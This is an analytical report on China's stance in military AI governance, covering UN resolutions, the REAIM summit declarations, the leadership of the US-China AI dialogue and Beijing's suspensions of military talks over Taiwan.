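A call for a larger UN role does not win over every developing country. On 25 November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. Zambia abstained because poorer countries lacked the resources to take part meaningfully in the global dialogue on AI. Some of the opposition was about procedure, and a Chinese draft might have done better.

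### Consultations with Russia

China also discusses military AI directly with Russia. In one round of consultations, the two governments compared their views on the technology's uses and risks, and promised to follow the expert group's guidelines on autonomous weapons. A Russian spokesperson said the meeting confirmed "the closeness of the Russian and Chinese approaches". Russia wanted to cooperate further, both with China directly and in international forums, especially the expert group.

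The evidence about these talks is weak. The details come from CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site summarising a South China Morning Post article, and the claim of closeness came from the Russian side. The two countries also voted differently. Russia voted against every resolution in the table for which its vote is listed, and China voted against none of them.

China and Russia may still agree about where to hold talks. Russia defended the expert group when voting no in 2023, and China asks for decisions by consensus. They could coordinate in Geneva but vote differently in New York, where China has more to lose by offending developing countries.

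### Principle, interest or status?

Chinese officials say they prefer the UN on principle, because all states should have equal standing in making rules. At the UN, a small country without AI companies takes part alongside the United States. The Global AI Governance Initiative, the peaceful-use resolution and China's objection to American-led groups all fit this explanation.

China's votes on autonomous weapons fit its argument for equality among states less well. Small states have the most influence in the General Assembly, where they can outvote the military powers, and most of them want rules. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa voted yes in both 2023 and 2024, while China abstained. Deciding by consensus instead gives every state a veto over weapons rules, which is most useful to the countries that build the weapons. A Chinese diplomat could still defend consensus as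 the truest form of equality, because no state has to accept rules that others have made.

The self-interest explanation is that consensus slows binding rules, which leaves the PLA free to develop its weapons. This fits the abstentions and Shen's emphasis on consensus, and the events of autumn 2026 also support it. According to Mako, China will support a binding agreement only after states agree on definitions and scope. The expert group agreed on a definition in September, but in October China abstained on a resolution calling for negotiations.

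China did not change its vote, even though it had just lost part of its stated reason for waiting. The explanation could be innocent, since the text may have left the scope of a treaty unsettled, or China may have objected to the Assembly putting pressure on the CCW.

Beijing wants forums such as the Conference on Disarmament, which also meets in Geneva and works by consensus, to be used for discussing general rules but not for questioning China's own forces. In August 2026 the United States and several other countries used a meeting of the conference to criticise China over a submarine-launched missile test and the notice it had given. China's new disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, accused them of misusing the conference for "microphone diplomacy", according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). He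 also said that China was not bound by the voluntary code of conduct they cited because it had not signed it.

China's concern for its status explains why it abstains rather than voting no. If China only wanted to stop binding rules, it could vote no with Russia. It loses little by abstaining, because the resolutions pass either way, and it avoids openly opposing countries it hopes to lead. Concern for status also fits China's support for the military AI resolutions, which let it side with more than 150 countries while giving up almost nothing.

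China has not led the developing world on limits to weapons. Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command and control, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed the 2025 resolution on military AI, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the countries pressing for negotiations in Geneva. China's 2026 resolution was about access to technology. China's interests are a better guide than status or principle to what it will accept on weapons. Status and perhaps principle matter more on access to technology, where pursuing them does not require the PLA to give anything up.

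### Does this rule out working with Washington?

On 28 September 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington to hold an AI dialogue, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the dialogue "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and said that China was ready to keep up exchanges with the United States. In the same answer to a journalist, he said that the UN should have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

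Guo evidently saw no conflict between UN talks and talks with Washington, since he presented the latter as a contribution to global governance. The UN could discuss rules for everyone while the two governments deal with dangers between themselves. If a Chinese drone strayed towards an American ship, for example, the two governments would need to talk directly, because a call among all 193 UN members would be impractical. Exchanging test methods would also be easier between two countries, since each would reveal its secrets to only one other government.

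However, Guo was talking about AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments face these threats from elsewhere, and China could discuss them without revealing anything about the PLA's own systems.

The consultations with Russia are better evidence on military AI because they show that Beijing does not insist on the UN for that subject. But Russia is a partner and the United States is a rival, so the missile test is closer to the American case. Li said that China had notified the United States and other countries before the launch, though he rejected their public demands about such notices. China gave its rival useful information directly while refusing to treat this as an obligation.

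Chinese officials could still use the UN as an excuse to avoid American questions. If Americans asked how often a Chinese targeting system fails, an official could reply that such questions should go to the UN in Geneva, knowing that nobody has to answer them there. American negotiators might make this harder by offering to report the general results of bilateral work to the UN, which would fit Guo's description of the dialogue. But the United States has voted against UN discussions of military AI and would first have to overcome its own objection to global governance.

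## Why did China back one military AI summit text and decline the next two?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together outside the UN. Each summit's hosts invite governments to endorse a text that is not legally binding. China endorsed the first text, in 2023. It sent delegations to the next two summits but endorsed neither text. The most likely reason is that the texts became more specific about what armed forces should do. A clause on nuclear weapons may have contributed to China's refusal in 2024, but not in 2026, when the text had no such clause.

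| Summit | Text | Governments that endorsed it | China | United States | Who spoke for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 on the host's list; more than 80 countries took part | Yes | Yes | Tan Jian, ambassador to the Netherlands |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61; 96 countries took part | No | Yes | Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department |
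| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45; 85 countries took part | No | No | Li Chijiang, deputy head of the same department |

### Did China sign in 2023?

A February 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, suggests that China did not back the first text. Reuters wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the US", endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the summits in The Hague and Seoul.

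That is true only of Seoul. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists China among the endorsers of the Hague text. Reuters had also reported China's endorsement twice before, in Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) and Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN had reported it too, in *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). The 2026 report probably conflated the two summits, since only the Seoul text was called a blueprint.

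The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) puts the number of signatories to the Seoul text at 61 but does not name them. China was clearly not among them. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) lists it as one of 30 countries that attended but did not sign. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) complained that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal, but did not deny it.

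The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has grown to 45 names since the summit but includes neither China nor the United States. Absences were common by then, with 24 of the 57 governments on the Dutch list missing from the Spanish one, including Poland, Estonia, Malaysia and Qatar.

### What the later texts added

The next table compares the main provisions of REAIM (2023), REAIM (2024) and REAIM (2026), with the number of each point in brackets.

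| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Adopting AI too early, without enough testing, may cause harm (8) | States commit to discussing measures such as rigorous testing protocols and continuous monitoring (10) | States should put testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement, certify systems where appropriate, and link each system to the uses it was tested for (15) |
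| Human control | Humans remain accountable for decisions, and oversight should allow for their limited time and abilities (6, 12) | Responsibility can never pass to machines, and humans keep "appropriate" involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force (9) | Software that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it (12) |
| Nuclear weapons | No provision | Humans keep control of the actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them (5) | No provision |
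| Sharing information | States should exchange good practices and lessons learned (8, 14, 18) | States should also develop confidence-building and risk-reduction measures (11) | States could share methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, hold table-top exercises, visit facilities and arrange crisis communication (23) |

The change is clearest on testing. In 2023 governments only recognised a danger, and in 2024 they agreed to discuss how to deal with it. The 2026 text contains instructions that a defence ministry could carry out. For example, a navy that had tested its recognition software on ships at sea should not use it to find lorries in a city until it had tested it for that too. States should also keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and consider assessing risks before they deploy a system.

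On human control, the main addition in 2026 was the point about software that advises commanders. China's policy papers barely cover such software, so endorsing the text would have widened China's published commitments. The added commitment would have restricted China little, because the text lets the "nature and degree" of human involvement depend on the circumstances.

The information-sharing provisions became more detailed but stayed voluntary. Visits would take place only where "feasible and consistent with national security", and a host could use that phrase to refuse any request.

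### What Chinese officials said

At The Hague, Tan Jian opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and urged countries to work through the UN, according to CGTN. He also objected to artificial barriers to science and technology. China endorsed the call to action even though the text mentions neither the UN nor hegemony.

Ma Shengkun made similar points in Seoul. He asked major powers to be prudent, respect other countries' security concerns and avoid misperception and miscalculation. He also encouraged all countries to strengthen risk assessment and personnel training, and to manage systems by grade, which presumably means applying stricter controls to more dangerous ones.

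The day after the summit, a Dragon TV reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details. She replied that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and explained its principles there, including a people-centred approach and multilateralism (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She said that other parties had received these principles well and that China would remain "open and constructive". She did not mention the blueprint, but nobody asked her about it in the published transcript, so we can infer little about China's reasons from her silence.

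In 2026 Li Chijiang presented China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and called for prudence, according to Geopolitechs' summary of his department's account of the summit. The closest thing to a published reason is Jin Liang's complaint in *Beijing Daily* about Western technological hegemony, which carries much less authority than an explanation from the ministry would.

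### Did the texts become too specific?

This explanation fits all three decisions, because China endorsed the vaguest text and declined the two more detailed ones. Government representatives in Seoul told Reuters that the blueprint was more "action-oriented" than its predecessor. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the A Coruña process, said, without naming China, that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

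However, China had already asked for much of the same content. Its 2021 position paper called for better assessment of AI and for trained operators, and Ma made similar points at the summit whose text China declined. Beijing therefore probably did not object to testing or training. As with the Political Declaration, it may have wanted to avoid questions about rules that the PLA has not published. The 2026 text would raise many such questions, for example about testing requirements in procurement, while the 2023 text would raise hardly any.

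The Hague text was also easier for an ambitious military to accept. It warns against adopting AI too early, but the same sentence adds that adopting it too late may put a military at a disadvantage. PLA writers would agree with both points.

### Was it the nuclear clause?

The Seoul blueprint banned nothing, and nuclear weapons took up part of one of its 20 points. Some coverage suggested otherwise, such as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), whose headline makes the blueprint sound like a treaty on nuclear weapons.

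Two months after Seoul, Xi affirmed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China probably had not rejected that principle in September. But the Seoul clause was wider. In it, states stressed the need for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. If a satellite detects a flash of heat, software classifies it as a missile launch, and a leader then decides whether to retaliate, a human has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the Seoul clause, a human would also have to be involved in judging what the flash was, because that judgement informs the leader's decision.

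China could accept the narrower principle and refuse the wider one without contradicting itself, especially if it wanted to leave room for AI in early warning. Xi also agreed to his statement as one of two equal parties, whereas the blueprint was meant for dozens of governments. But neither Mao nor Ma mentioned nuclear weapons in their reported remarks, so this explanation remains a guess. The clause was also gone by 2026, and China still declined.

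### Was it American sponsorship?

The Netherlands and South Korea hosted or co-hosted all three summits, joined by Britain, Kenya and Singapore in Seoul and by Spain in A Coruña. The United States did not host or co-host any of them, but it was influential. It launched its own Political Declaration at the Hague summit, and South Korean officials said the Seoul blueprint covered much of the same ground, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In point 19 of the blueprint, states also "acknowledge" several UN processes and the US declaration, which China had not joined.

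China and the United States both endorsed the Hague text, so China did not refuse everything that Washington supported. In their CISS report a month later, Zhu and Su accused American officials of using the summit to present their country as a model of "responsible AI" and gain influence over international rules, but they did not criticise the text itself.

American sponsorship might have mattered more in Seoul. Point 6 of the blueprint could also have reminded Beijing of American policy. In it, states call for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors", without defining the term. Chinese officials who had heard Americans contrast their own responsible conduct with China's could have read this as support for export controls on China, even though the same point protects access to AI for non-military uses.

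China's decision not to endorse the 2026 text is harder to explain this way, because the text does not mention the Political Declaration and the United States did not endorse it either. If American backing had been the main obstacle, China could have signed and looked more responsible than Washington. Spain kept accepting endorsements after the summit, so China could have waited to see what the United States did. Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, endorsed the text, so it evidently did not see the text as a Western project to avoid.

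### Was it the UN, or Russia?

China's preference for the UN explains its decision to decline the 2026 text better than its decision to decline the 2024 one. At the time of the February 2023 and September 2024 summits, the General Assembly had not adopted a resolution on military AI. By February 2026 it had adopted two and planned a meeting in Geneva for June. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) described that meeting as part of a more formal process that was more inclusive of states. China could therefore decline the summit text and still discuss military AI at the UN.

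The Netherlands and South Korea also proposed the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, and China very probably voted for it, which suggests that China had no general objection to working on texts from those two governments. But the resolution also demanded much less than the A Coruña text did, so the vote could reflect a preference for either the UN or vague commitments. The wording of the summit texts does not support the UN explanation, because China endorsed the 2023 text, which does not name the UN, and did not endorse the two later ones, which refer to the UN's work in some detail.

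Russia's exclusion is an even weaker explanation. According to TechSpot, the organisers did not invite Russia to the summit in The Hague. Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier and was already a close partner of China, yet China attended and endorsed the text. Beijing might have cared more about Russia's absence later, but nothing in Ma's or Mao's reported remarks suggests that it did.

Of the five explanations, only the growing detail of the texts fits all three summits without further assumptions. But three decisions are a small sample for testing five explanations, and China may have had different reasons in 2024 and 2026. The nuclear clause and the acknowledgement of the American declaration could have added to its doubts in Seoul, and the new UN process could have made it easier to decline in A Coruña.

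### Attending without endorsing

China kept sending officials who work on the subject. An ambassador represented it in The Hague, and a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department led each of the next two delegations. China could have stayed away or sent a junior diplomat from the local embassy, so its choice of officials suggests that it wanted more than to be seen there.

CISS organised a group of Chinese experts for the Seoul summit at South Korea's invitation (CISS 2024). In A Coruña, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, spoke on a panel about confidence-building measures for military AI, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026). Lauren Kahn, an American researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, was on the same panel. Xiao described China's views on managing risk and her centre's unofficial talks with Americans. Other governments had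 endorsed such measures by the time the summit closed on 5 February, but China's had not.

On the four-step scale of receptivity, China's conduct at the summits shows that it will state principles and discuss military AI with many countries at once. It leaves open whether China will exchange information about the PLA's systems. China declined to endorse the later texts, but a government may tell one rival in private what it would not promise to dozens of countries in public. The same is true of the United States, which also declined the A Coruña text but had agreed to an AI incident channel with China by September.

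The 2023 text may be the most useful of the three to an American negotiator. By backing it, China supported "the exchange of good practices and lessons learnt among states" on military AI and recognised that too little testing can cause harm. These statements are vague, but an American official could begin by asking which lessons China is willing to exchange.

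## Who speaks for China in AI talks with the United States?

Diplomats led China's side in the first official AI talks with the United States, in 2024. Trade negotiators under Vice Premier He Lifeng have led it since September 2026. Public accounts of these sessions name no PLA officer or Pentagon official, but they do not list everyone present, so they do not rule out that either military attended.

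| Date | Place | Lead for China | Lead for the United States | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Near San Francisco | Xi Jinping | Joe Biden | Agreement to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Yang Tao, foreign ministry | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | First AI dialogue |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump | Agreement to resume talks |
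| September 2026 | New York | He Lifeng, vice premier | Scott Bessent, Treasury | First session under the trade consultations |
| November 2026 | Unconfirmed | He Lifeng (expected) | Scott Bessent (expected) | No confirmation that it took place |

### Geneva, 2024

Yang Tao headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. China's readout of the Geneva talks also listed the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. On the American side, it listed the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Party office came closest to a military link, because the commission it serves coordinates foreign policy across the whole system and has traditionally included the defence minister.

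The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The article credits the Geneva meeting with producing the November 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. That may overstate the meeting's role, since Biden and Xi made the statement themselves six months later. If the talks did help, civilian officials prepared a commitment about China's most sensitive weapons without any military officer visibly taking part.

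### The move to the trade team

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not say who would run it. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen weeks to start.

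The United States chose its lead first. According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, Reuters reported on 4 September, citing people who knew about the preparations, that Bessent would lead the American side. When a journalist asked about the report three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on AI (Xinhua).

He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a four-paragraph Xinhua report in China Daily, is about trade until its last sentence, which covers AI. American officials described the same meeting as primarily about AI, according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*. Each government may have emphasized the part it cared about more, or the part it wanted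 its own public to notice.

China's commerce ministry, not its foreign ministry, then explained the arrangement. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Calling it the first leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. Four days later, the ministry added that He Lifeng and Bessent would establish the dialogue as heads of the two trade teams, and that the next session would take place before the end of November (Global Times).

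The foreign ministry still has a role in military AI. In late November 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site ElBalad, which cited the South China Morning Post. So if Americans raise military AI with He Lifeng's team, they are talking to people who neither command the PLA nor handle China's diplomacy on the subject.

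### Did the November round take place?

Who speaks for China in AI talks with the United States remains unsettled. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke by video in early November, but Report's *Bessent and He Lifeng discuss US-China trade relations* (2026) mentions only trade and economic matters. On 10 November Bessent said that the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The summit was probably not the promised round of talks, because five days later a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next session as set for November.

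The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the session, but it quoted neither. It also said the September agreement was for a session in the fourth quarter, whereas the official texts specify November. As of 4 December, there seem to be no reports that the session took place.

China's commerce ministry is usually quick to publicise such meetings. It announced on 25 November that Chinese and American farm trade officials had met in Beijing on the previous two days, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). It would be odd for the ministry to announce farm talks but not an AI session led by a vice premier. A postponement therefore seems somewhat more likely than an unannounced meeting, but this is a guess based on the lack of an announcement. If the session did take place, the attendees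 are not publicly known.

We know more about what each side meant to discuss. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very tight in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three possible topics:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major" one;
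- which incidents the governments should report to each other, and how fast;
- how to place AI governance in a wider framework of exchanges, with full Chinese participation and more countries heard.

Bessent's list only partly overlapped with China's. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

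Neither list explicitly includes a military item. Bessent's phrase about human judgment could cover weapons, but it could equally cover a rule that a doctor must approve a diagnosis made by software. An AFP preview of the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called military use a potential flashpoint, but that description came from AFP, not from either government's agenda.

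### Why it matters who is in the room

If an American negotiator asked how often a Chinese targeting system loses track of a ship when an enemy jams its radar, any answer would be in the records of a PLA test range or of the Central Military Commission department that oversees weapons development. He Lifeng, a vice premier in the State Council, China's civilian government, cannot order either to hand it over, because the PLA answers to the Party through the commission. The foreign and commerce ministries have no more power over the PLA than he does, and even the defence ministry would have to request the information.

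The question would have to go up to Xi, who has authority over both He Lifeng and the armed forces, and then down to the testers, and the answer would have to come back the same way. This route is practical for one sentence about nuclear weapons, which Xi can settle himself. It is much less practical for test methods, because engineers have to ask follow-up questions, such as how strong the jamming was and what the testers counted as a failure.

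The military has not been entirely absent, because Xi and the US presidents who agreed with him at two summits to hold AI talks were also their countries' commanders-in-chief. They can commit their armed forces to a principle, but they don't know details such as how a particular drone performed in trials.

Washington has the same problem in a milder form. The Treasury does not own the Pentagon's test data either, but the National Security Council exists to coordinate such departments, and one of its officials co-led the delegation in 2024. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the public that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or who would monitor it. A treasury secretary is not well placed to explain it,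 because the answer depends on how military commanders give orders.

### Why has the PLA stayed out?

The readouts give no reason, so the explanations have to be tested against the pattern of who came.

Secrecy is an obvious but incomplete explanation for the Chinese military's absence from the talks. An officer could reveal something by answering one question and declining to answer the next, but governments often send officers to talks with instructions to say very little. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the Pentagon, which publishes much more about its testing, was absent.

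Rivalry between ministries explains who leads the talks better than it explains who is missing. A ministry that wins control of a dialogue tends to invite its own counterparts, and the change from diplomats to trade negotiators shows how much the format depends on the leading agency. In Geneva, though, the foreign ministry was joined by at least five other Chinese bodies, including the internet regulator. It could presumably have included the defence ministry too, so the military's absence was probably deliberate.

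Chinese leaders may prefer to keep AI talks with the United States civilian, since they seem to treat AI and military relations as separate subjects. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI should stay under human control and urged "our two militaries" to maintain regular dialogue and improve crisis communication, but he did not connect the two. Keeping the AI talks civilian would protect them from disputes between the armed forces. It would also spare China questions about the PLA while it complains about American chip controls. Chinese experts do not always separate the subjects, however. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed both red lines for AI in nuclear command and AI-enabled fraud as topics for the two governments.

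American choices about format explain at least as much. The Trump administration put Bessent, whose established Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, in charge of the talks, and its first stated aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Neither choice required a military officer at the talks. Trump was also wary of the subject. Hours before meeting Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The Biden administration had different aims and a different format, but the readout of its Geneva meeting named no Pentagon official either.

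Both governments apparently prefer civilian talks. This is an inference, but it fits the record best because it explains why both the Pentagon and the PLA were absent in 2024 and 2026. Washington could test it clearly by offering to bring a Pentagon testing official and asking Beijing to send a counterpart. Public accounts mention no such offer, so the PLA's absence so far cannot count as a Chinese refusal.

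### The case for a senior economic channel

He Lifeng has far more standing than the diplomat who led China's delegation in Geneva. As a vice premier, he ranks three grades above the head of a ministry department. He is also a member of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. When he makes a promise, other ministries have reason to assume that Xi approves.

His channel with Bessent also meets often and produces results. The September talks were the eighth round of trade consultations. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which began work in late September, and specialists in its agriculture group met in November. Progress on AI was faster at first. Bessent said on 21 September that the United States had proposed a way for the governments to notify each other of incidents, and by the end of that week both presidents had agreed to set one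 up.

The channel has stayed open through some serious disputes. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the American chip rule of 16 November, but a week later American farm officials were in Beijing for talks with the ministry. Talks between the two armed forces have often been more fragile, as the next section describes.

Civilian talks could also make military AI safer, because militaries increasingly build on models that private companies developed for general use. If both governments learned better ways to test such a model before its release, they might catch some faults before any army adopted it. For example, a test might find that a model invents sources when it has too little information, which would matter as much in an intelligence report as in a student's essay. Civilian officials could compare such tests without discussing weapons, and Bessent's proposed exchange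 on testing is close to this.

### Why it probably cannot reach military testing

A civilian test covers an AI model but not the weapon that uses it. A company's model might pass every check before release. The PLA could then train it further on classified radar recordings, connect it to a coastal missile battery and give an officer thirty seconds to decide whether to accept its advice. Whether the finished system mistakes a ferry for a troop ship would depend on the recordings, the radar, the officer and the time limit. The trade officials would have tested none of these, and most of the officials would not be allowed to know about them.

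The economic channel also ties AI safety to other bargains. He Lifeng's team can offer progress on AI in return for tariff cuts or chips. This may help the two sides reach an agreement, but it also gives both a reason to withhold cooperation on safety as leverage. The farm talks went ahead after the commerce ministry's threat over chips, but nobody has confirmed that the AI round did. There is no evidence that the chip rule delayed it. Still, a safety dialogue that depends on a trade truce could easily end when the truce does.

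The record so far suggests that the economic channel is better suited to general principles and civilian models than to weapons. Civilian officials led the talks that preceded the 2024 nuclear statement, and if Bessent's account is right, he secured a broader military principle in 2026. Neither government has published anything showing that the armed forces compared procedures afterward in either case.

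The trade consultations offer a model for closing this gap. The Board of Trade handles farm products through a working group of officials who know the subject. He Lifeng and Bessent could likewise keep overall charge of the AI dialogue and create a small group on military testing, with members from the Central Military Commission and the Pentagon. The group could begin with a modest task, such as comparing what each side means by a failed test. Neither He nor Bessent could appoint its members, so Xi and Trump would have to order their armed forces to take part.

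## Does Beijing cut off military talks to protest over Taiwan?

Yes, Beijing has done so repeatedly, though Taiwan has not been the only reason. Between August 2022 and November 2024, China cancelled three sets of military talks, refused a call between defence ministers, halted arms control consultations and declined a meeting of ministers. In 2026 it was more selective, delaying a senior Pentagon official's visit while officers from both sides kept meeting about safety at sea. There is little evidence that cutting off talks has changed American policy on Taiwan. Such interruptions would be a serious problem for cooperation on testing military AI, which would take years of regular meetings.

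### The channels

The two militaries have several ways of talking, which do different jobs:

- **Defense Policy Coordination Talks.** Officials from the Pentagon and the PLA discuss policy and plan exchanges.
- **Maritime safety talks.** Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, naval and air officers review encounters between their ships and aircraft. They also check how well both sides have followed the rules of behaviour that they agreed in 2014.
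- **Theatre commanders' talks.** The PLA has five regional theatre commands. The commander of the Eastern or Southern theatre can speak to the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, whose forces he would face in a crisis over Taiwan.
- **The defence hotline.** The telephone line of 2008 links the two defence ministries, but only after both have agreed to a call.
- **The crisis communication working group.** Its members discuss how the two militaries should contact each other in an emergency.

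Diplomats run the arms control consultations, which are separate from the military talks and cover nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. The November 2023 round was the first in five years, according to a VOA editorial setting out the US government's view.

### What China suspended, and for how long

| Date | Trigger | What China stopped | China's stated reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
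| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Policy talks, maritime safety talks and theatre commanders' talks | She went despite China's "strong opposition" | 15 months until the agreement to resume; 17 to 25 months until the talks themselves |
| February 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | A call between defence ministers | The US had not created the right atmosphere | The ministers next held talks in April 2024 |
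| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Arms control consultations | The sales had damaged the "political atmosphere" | No clear public sign of a new round by December 2026 |
| November 2024 | American conduct over Taiwan | A meeting of defence ministers in Laos | The US could not harm China's core interests and expect normal exchanges | The ministers spoke in September 2025 |

Pelosi was speaker of the US House of Representatives when she visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August 2022 China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It "canceled" the three military items and "suspended" five civilian ones: talks on climate change, and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants. Three days later the defence ministry's Wu Qian called the measures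 "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" and a "necessary warning", China Daily reported.

By "canceled," China probably meant particular meetings rather than a permanent end to talks. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, translates China as calling off "the phone call" between theatre leaders and "the meeting" on maritime safety. The maritime agreement stayed in force. China had also suspended military exchanges after large arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010.

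The ministry did not list the hotline, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says that Beijing suspended it that month. Whether it was suspended may not matter much, because a hotline doesn't help in a crisis if one side declines to use it. On 4 February 2023, for example, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon said that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked straight afterwards for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China refused. China's defence ministry said that the United States had attacked a civilian airship and had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

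Neither the balloon nor the next refusal had anything to do with Taiwan. In June 2023, Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to hold talks with Austin at a conference in Singapore while Li was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons.

Biden and Xi agreed to restore the three military channels when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime talks in April, but the theatre commanders did not speak until September. By then China had stopped the arms control consultations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024) records Lin announcing the halt in answer to a journalist's question. He said responsibility "fully lies with the US", and Washington would have to respect China's core interests before talks could continue.

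*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the sales that came before the halt. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Washington announced four packages totaling just over $1 billion, the last for loitering munitions and other drones. Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing.

In November 2024, China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first breakdown in the defence talks for a year. The refusal came within days of Xi and Biden's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, so Xi was evidently willing to endorse a principle with Biden even when his defence minister refused a meeting.

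### From Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, 2025–2026

Military contact improved under Trump. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October 2025, a day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Hegseth said afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate", according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. Dong wanted more contact between frontline troops. He also asked the United States to take a clear stand against Taiwanese independence, according to TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests*.

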